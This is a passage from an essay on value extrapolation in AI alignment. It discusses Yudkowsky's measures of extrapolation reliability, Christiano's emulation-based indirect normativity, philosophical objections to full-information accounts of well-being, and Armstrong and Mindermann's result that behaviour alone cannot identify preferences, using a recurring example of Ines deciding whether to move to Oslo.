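Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might or might not want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

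Yudkowsky also recognised that someone must supply a starting definition before the process can improve on it. He thought reasonable starting definitions might all lead to much the same result, or might settle on different results, each best by its own standards. He was willing to accept any of these as long as people ended up with a good future. That may be reasonable for humanity's future, which could go well in many ways, but if two definitions give different answers about whether Ines wants to live in Oslo, at most one of them is right.

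### A person with unlimited time to think

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter formula for a single person. The value of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

Defining preferences by what a person would judge in other circumstances is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a process for finding out what is valuable because they cannot write it down directly.

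In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a process mathematically precise. According to his summary in *formalizing value extrapolation*, designers would take an emulation of a human (a detailed model of a particular brain) and put it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. The AI would then adopt whatever values the emulated person eventually settled on. It could reason about the result without running the process, just as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to perform. Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

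The definition is precise only after the designers have decided whose brain to use, what environment to put it in and what counts as its final answer. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses hunger as an example of a detail that looks technical but may matter a lot. Its writer finds that he is less charitable and thinks less clearly when he is hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But leaving it out might also weaken the emulated person's sympathy for others, which seems to depend partly on knowing what it is like to suffer. A designer could also let the emulated person feel hunger but make no decisions until he has eaten. The designers have to choose before the emulation starts, and each option could lead to different conclusions after centuries of thought.

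Readers of Christiano's summary also doubted that the person's values would survive the process. One imagined spending a lifetime in a box to answer an obvious moral question, and thought he might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by creating a pleasant place and a community to work with. The reader answered that early decisions about this environment could affect all later ones, and that designing a world from scratch might change someone's character considerably.

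Christiano himself pointed out another way the person's values could change. The person would notice that the computers around him were impossibly powerful and conclude that he was in a hypothetical situation. Christiano thought that making this discovery would change his own views about whether hypothetical people matter. Another reader worried that an emulated person who cares a lot about himself may direct the AI to benefit the emulation and neglect the real person whose values it was supposed to find.

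In a later proposal, Christiano tried to rely on people who would live in the real world and be as similar as possible to actual people. A minor reason he gave was that the hypothetical humans in the 2012 proposal were so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

### Objections from the theory of well-being

Philosophers argued about a similar idea for years before anyone applied it to AI. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. In Peter Railton's influential 1986 version, it is what her fully informed self would want her actual, less informed self to want.

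David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single person could have all the information such accounts require. To judge whether a life in Oslo would be better for her than her present one, Ines would need to know what each is like from the inside, and a description may not be enough. She could live through the two lives in turn, but her memory of the first would change her experience of the second. If she remembered living abroad, for example, she couldn't find out what it is like never to have left home. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the lives would have given her conflicting views of what matters, and Sobel saw no reason to assume that the recovered memories would leave her with one reliable standpoint for comparing them.

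Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people also need particular traits to appreciate particular lives. Someone may have to be devout to understand what is good about life in a convent and irreverent to understand what is good about life as a satirist, and no one can be fully both at once. If the designers change Ines enough to let her appreciate every life, the resulting person may be so different that Ines could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should have any authority over her.

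Railton's version partly answers Rosati. The informed Ines says what she would want for the actual Ines, so she can take into account the actual Ines's ordinary memory and sick father. A fully informed Fred would have no use for a map, but he could still want the actual Fred to have one. This prevents the informed person from simply imposing her own tastes, but it doesn't explain why the informed Ines's idea of what is good for the actual Ines should count for more than the actual Ines's own.

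A defender of these accounts can also require less information. Ines only has to compare two lives, and a long talk with colleagues who have moved abroad might tell her most of what matters. Or the designers could consult several versions of her, each of whom knows one life well, and have them debate. Sobel's objection is much weaker against these modest accounts, although the designers would need a rule for combining the answers if the versions of Ines disagreed. Neither objection has much force against giving Fred one fact about a box. Both become serious as the idealisation gets longer, so they apply more to the centuries of thought in Christiano's proposal than to Armstrong's short prompts.

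### Two designers and one Ines

Two easily confused problems remain with both short prompts and long reflection. Ines's answer depends on how she imagines the scenario, and the designer has to choose which version of Ines to consult.

Suppose that Ines cares about only two things, closeness to her relatives and the quality of her work. On a scale from 0 to 10, life at home would give her 8 for closeness and 4 for work, and life in Oslo would give her 5 and 9. If w is the weight she puts on closeness and 1 − w the weight she puts on work, then

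value of home = 8w + 4(1 − w) and value of Oslo = 5w + 9(1 − w).

She prefers home if w is greater than 0.625. Her present weight is 0.6, so with correct beliefs she would narrowly prefer Oslo, by 6.6 to 6.4. If she wrongly assumed that her husband would have to stay behind, she might give Oslo only 2 for closeness, which would lower its value to 4.8. This problem comes from the scenario she builds, and a designer can solve it as in Fred's case, by correcting the belief.

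Suppose two designers both think she should experience each life before a machine relies on her judgement. One would simulate a year in Oslo and then a year at home, so that she decides in familiar surroundings. The other would end with Oslo, so that the less familiar life is fresh in her mind. Each year would also change what she cares about. A year in Oslo would absorb her in her work and move w halfway to 0.4, and a year at home would move it halfway to 0.8.

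| Version of Ines | Weight on closeness | Value of home | Value of Oslo | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is today, with correct beliefs | 0.60 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Oslo |
| After a year in Oslo, then a year at home | 0.65 | 6.6 | 6.4 | Home |
| After a year at home, then a year in Oslo | 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.8 | Oslo |

The designers agree about all the facts and give Ines the same two experiences, but they would reach opposite conclusions about what she wants. The possible versions of Ines picture the same Oslo and disagree because their values differ, so more information about Oslo would not resolve their disagreement.

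The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a simulated year would change anyone's values. If the effect is small, the order will matter only for close decisions like this one. But a proposal that covers centuries of reflection would involve many experiences, and each change in values could affect what the person chose to think about next.

Yudkowsky could reply that this is spread, and that the AI should notice it and not act. That is a good answer if the AI compares both orders. But if a designer has written one order into the definition, the outcome is completely predictable and the AI will detect no spread.

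Another reply is to ask Ines which order she would like, in keeping with Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating as people wish. This seems better than leaving the decision to the designer, since it is at least hers. But the Ines who decides has lived neither year, and people can be mistaken about how they should reflect. If the designers try to correct such a mistake by consulting a better-informed Ines, they have to choose which one. They can stop this regress by giving some version of her the last word, and one reason to choose today's Ines is that she actually exists. Philosophers face a similar choice when they specify a selection function in a theory of counterfactuals, but a mistake there doesn't affect where Ines lives.

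### What behaviour cannot settle

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by learning Ines's values from what she does. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour cannot settle the matter without further assumptions. They described a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. They divided this into a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which is the way she turns her wants into actions, including all her mistakes:

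p(R) = π.

Very different pairs of planners and reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. These three fit anything Ines might do:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always makes the best choice | Rewards whatever Ines does |
| Always makes the worst choice | Penalises whatever Ines does |
| Follows Ines's habits and ignores rewards | Gives every outcome the same value |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here, because all three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. Each is little more than a description of what Ines does. The sensible explanation, that she wants certain things and makes certain mistakes in pursuing them, has to describe the wants and the mistakes separately, so it is probably more complicated.

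Collecting more of Ines's replies wouldn't help, since π already includes what she would do in every hypothetical situation and still fits all three explanations. Armstrong's map also includes the mental model and the judgement behind each reply, but a designer still has to assume that these inner judgements count as preferences. The introduction to a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes a similar division of labour in his later work. The AI does most of the inferring, and people have to build in the right assumptions and a method for combining the results. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the method ties each simple preference to the mental model the person was using at the time. It then sorts the preferences into levels, such as preferences and preferences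 about preferences, and combines them from the top down.

### People's models of one another

Armstrong thinks people already share many of the assumptions a designer needs. Suppose someone offers more for a violin after seeing a large, irrelevant number. Psychologists call this anchoring and consider it a bias. Her behaviour would be the same if she genuinely wanted to pay more for violins after seeing large numbers, but almost everybody would find that explanation ridiculous for a human being.

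According to Armstrong, people agree about this because they use the same kind of mental processes to interpret one another, and much the same processes to interpret themselves. Ines's view of her own motives will therefore tend to match both Tomas's view and a stranger's. Armstrong proposes that designers assume these shared interpretations are roughly correct. A machine could then rule out the possibility that Ines is a perverse planner who always makes the worst choice, because no one would describe her that way.

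This is a strong argument for ordinary cases. If Ines cancels a holiday to sit with her father in hospital, people would agree that she did it because she cares about him, not because she likes hospitals. Such agreement could also help with idealisation. Most people would say that Fred wants the diamond, not box A, and that we learn less about someone from a decision made in a drunken rage than from one made calmly.

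But the proposal adds an assumption, as Armstrong says, so behaviour alone still doesn't reveal values, and people could share an interpretation that is wrong. He also accepts that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. People seem to read one another less well across political lines. The pro-choice and pro-life students who rated abortions greatly overestimated how far the other camp's ratings would differ from their own. They may have used the same mental process as everyone else, but they started from false beliefs about their opponents.

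A commenter in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises a more basic doubt, suggesting that a person's fundamental norms leave her moral views largely undetermined and that her environment shapes much of what she believes, especially how people around her compete for status. Two people with the same fundamental norms could then hold different views because they have different social circles. The commenter also worries that some of this competition makes people want to protect their present views from further reflection. A process that respects people's wishes about how to extrapolate their views might have to leave those views unchanged.

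### From ordinary cases to unfamiliar ones

The proposals in which a person reflects at length are most useful for situations that nobody has experienced, because a machine could usually just ask about ordinary ones. Armstrong's claim therefore has to hold for unfamiliar cases too. There is some reason to think it does, since people with similar minds might also react similarly to new things, just as two calculators of the same make agree on sums that neither has done.

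On the other hand, people have had years of practice at interpreting grief and anger, with others correcting their mistakes, but nobody has had that practice with Neanderthal neighbours. In the experiments on imaginary machines, people who read identical descriptions still disagreed about what would have happened. This suggests that agreement can fail even in quite simple cases if they are unfamiliar.

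In AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses the general problem of extending a concept to cases it wasn't designed for. Sometimes a concept has only one natural extension. Many of Newton's concepts failed when physicists discovered that light has the same measured speed however the observer is moving, and Armstrong doesn't think there were really several ways to revise them. But he says that other concepts can have several extensions. Physicists could also test their revisions by measurement, and it is not clear how anyone would test a revised moral concept.

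Suppose Ines and Tomas both think people should be willing to spend about two years of their lives looking after an ailing parent. They have never disagreed about a real case. Someone then asks them to imagine a world in which people live to 160 instead of 80. Ines has always thought of this duty as a fixed number of years, so she still says two. Tomas has always thought of it as one fortieth of a lifetime, so he now says four. They imagine the same world but disagree about what people in it owe their parents, and no question about an 80-year life would have revealed the disagreement.

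Perhaps neither of them had a rule before they heard the question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences represent human values adequately. Ines may care deeply about her parents without having any preference about how long to look after someone who lives to 160. A machine that estimated her reaction to a short prompt would still get an answer, but the answer might depend on the phrasing. She would probably say two years if the prompt mentioned "two years", and might well say four if it mentioned "a fortieth of your life".
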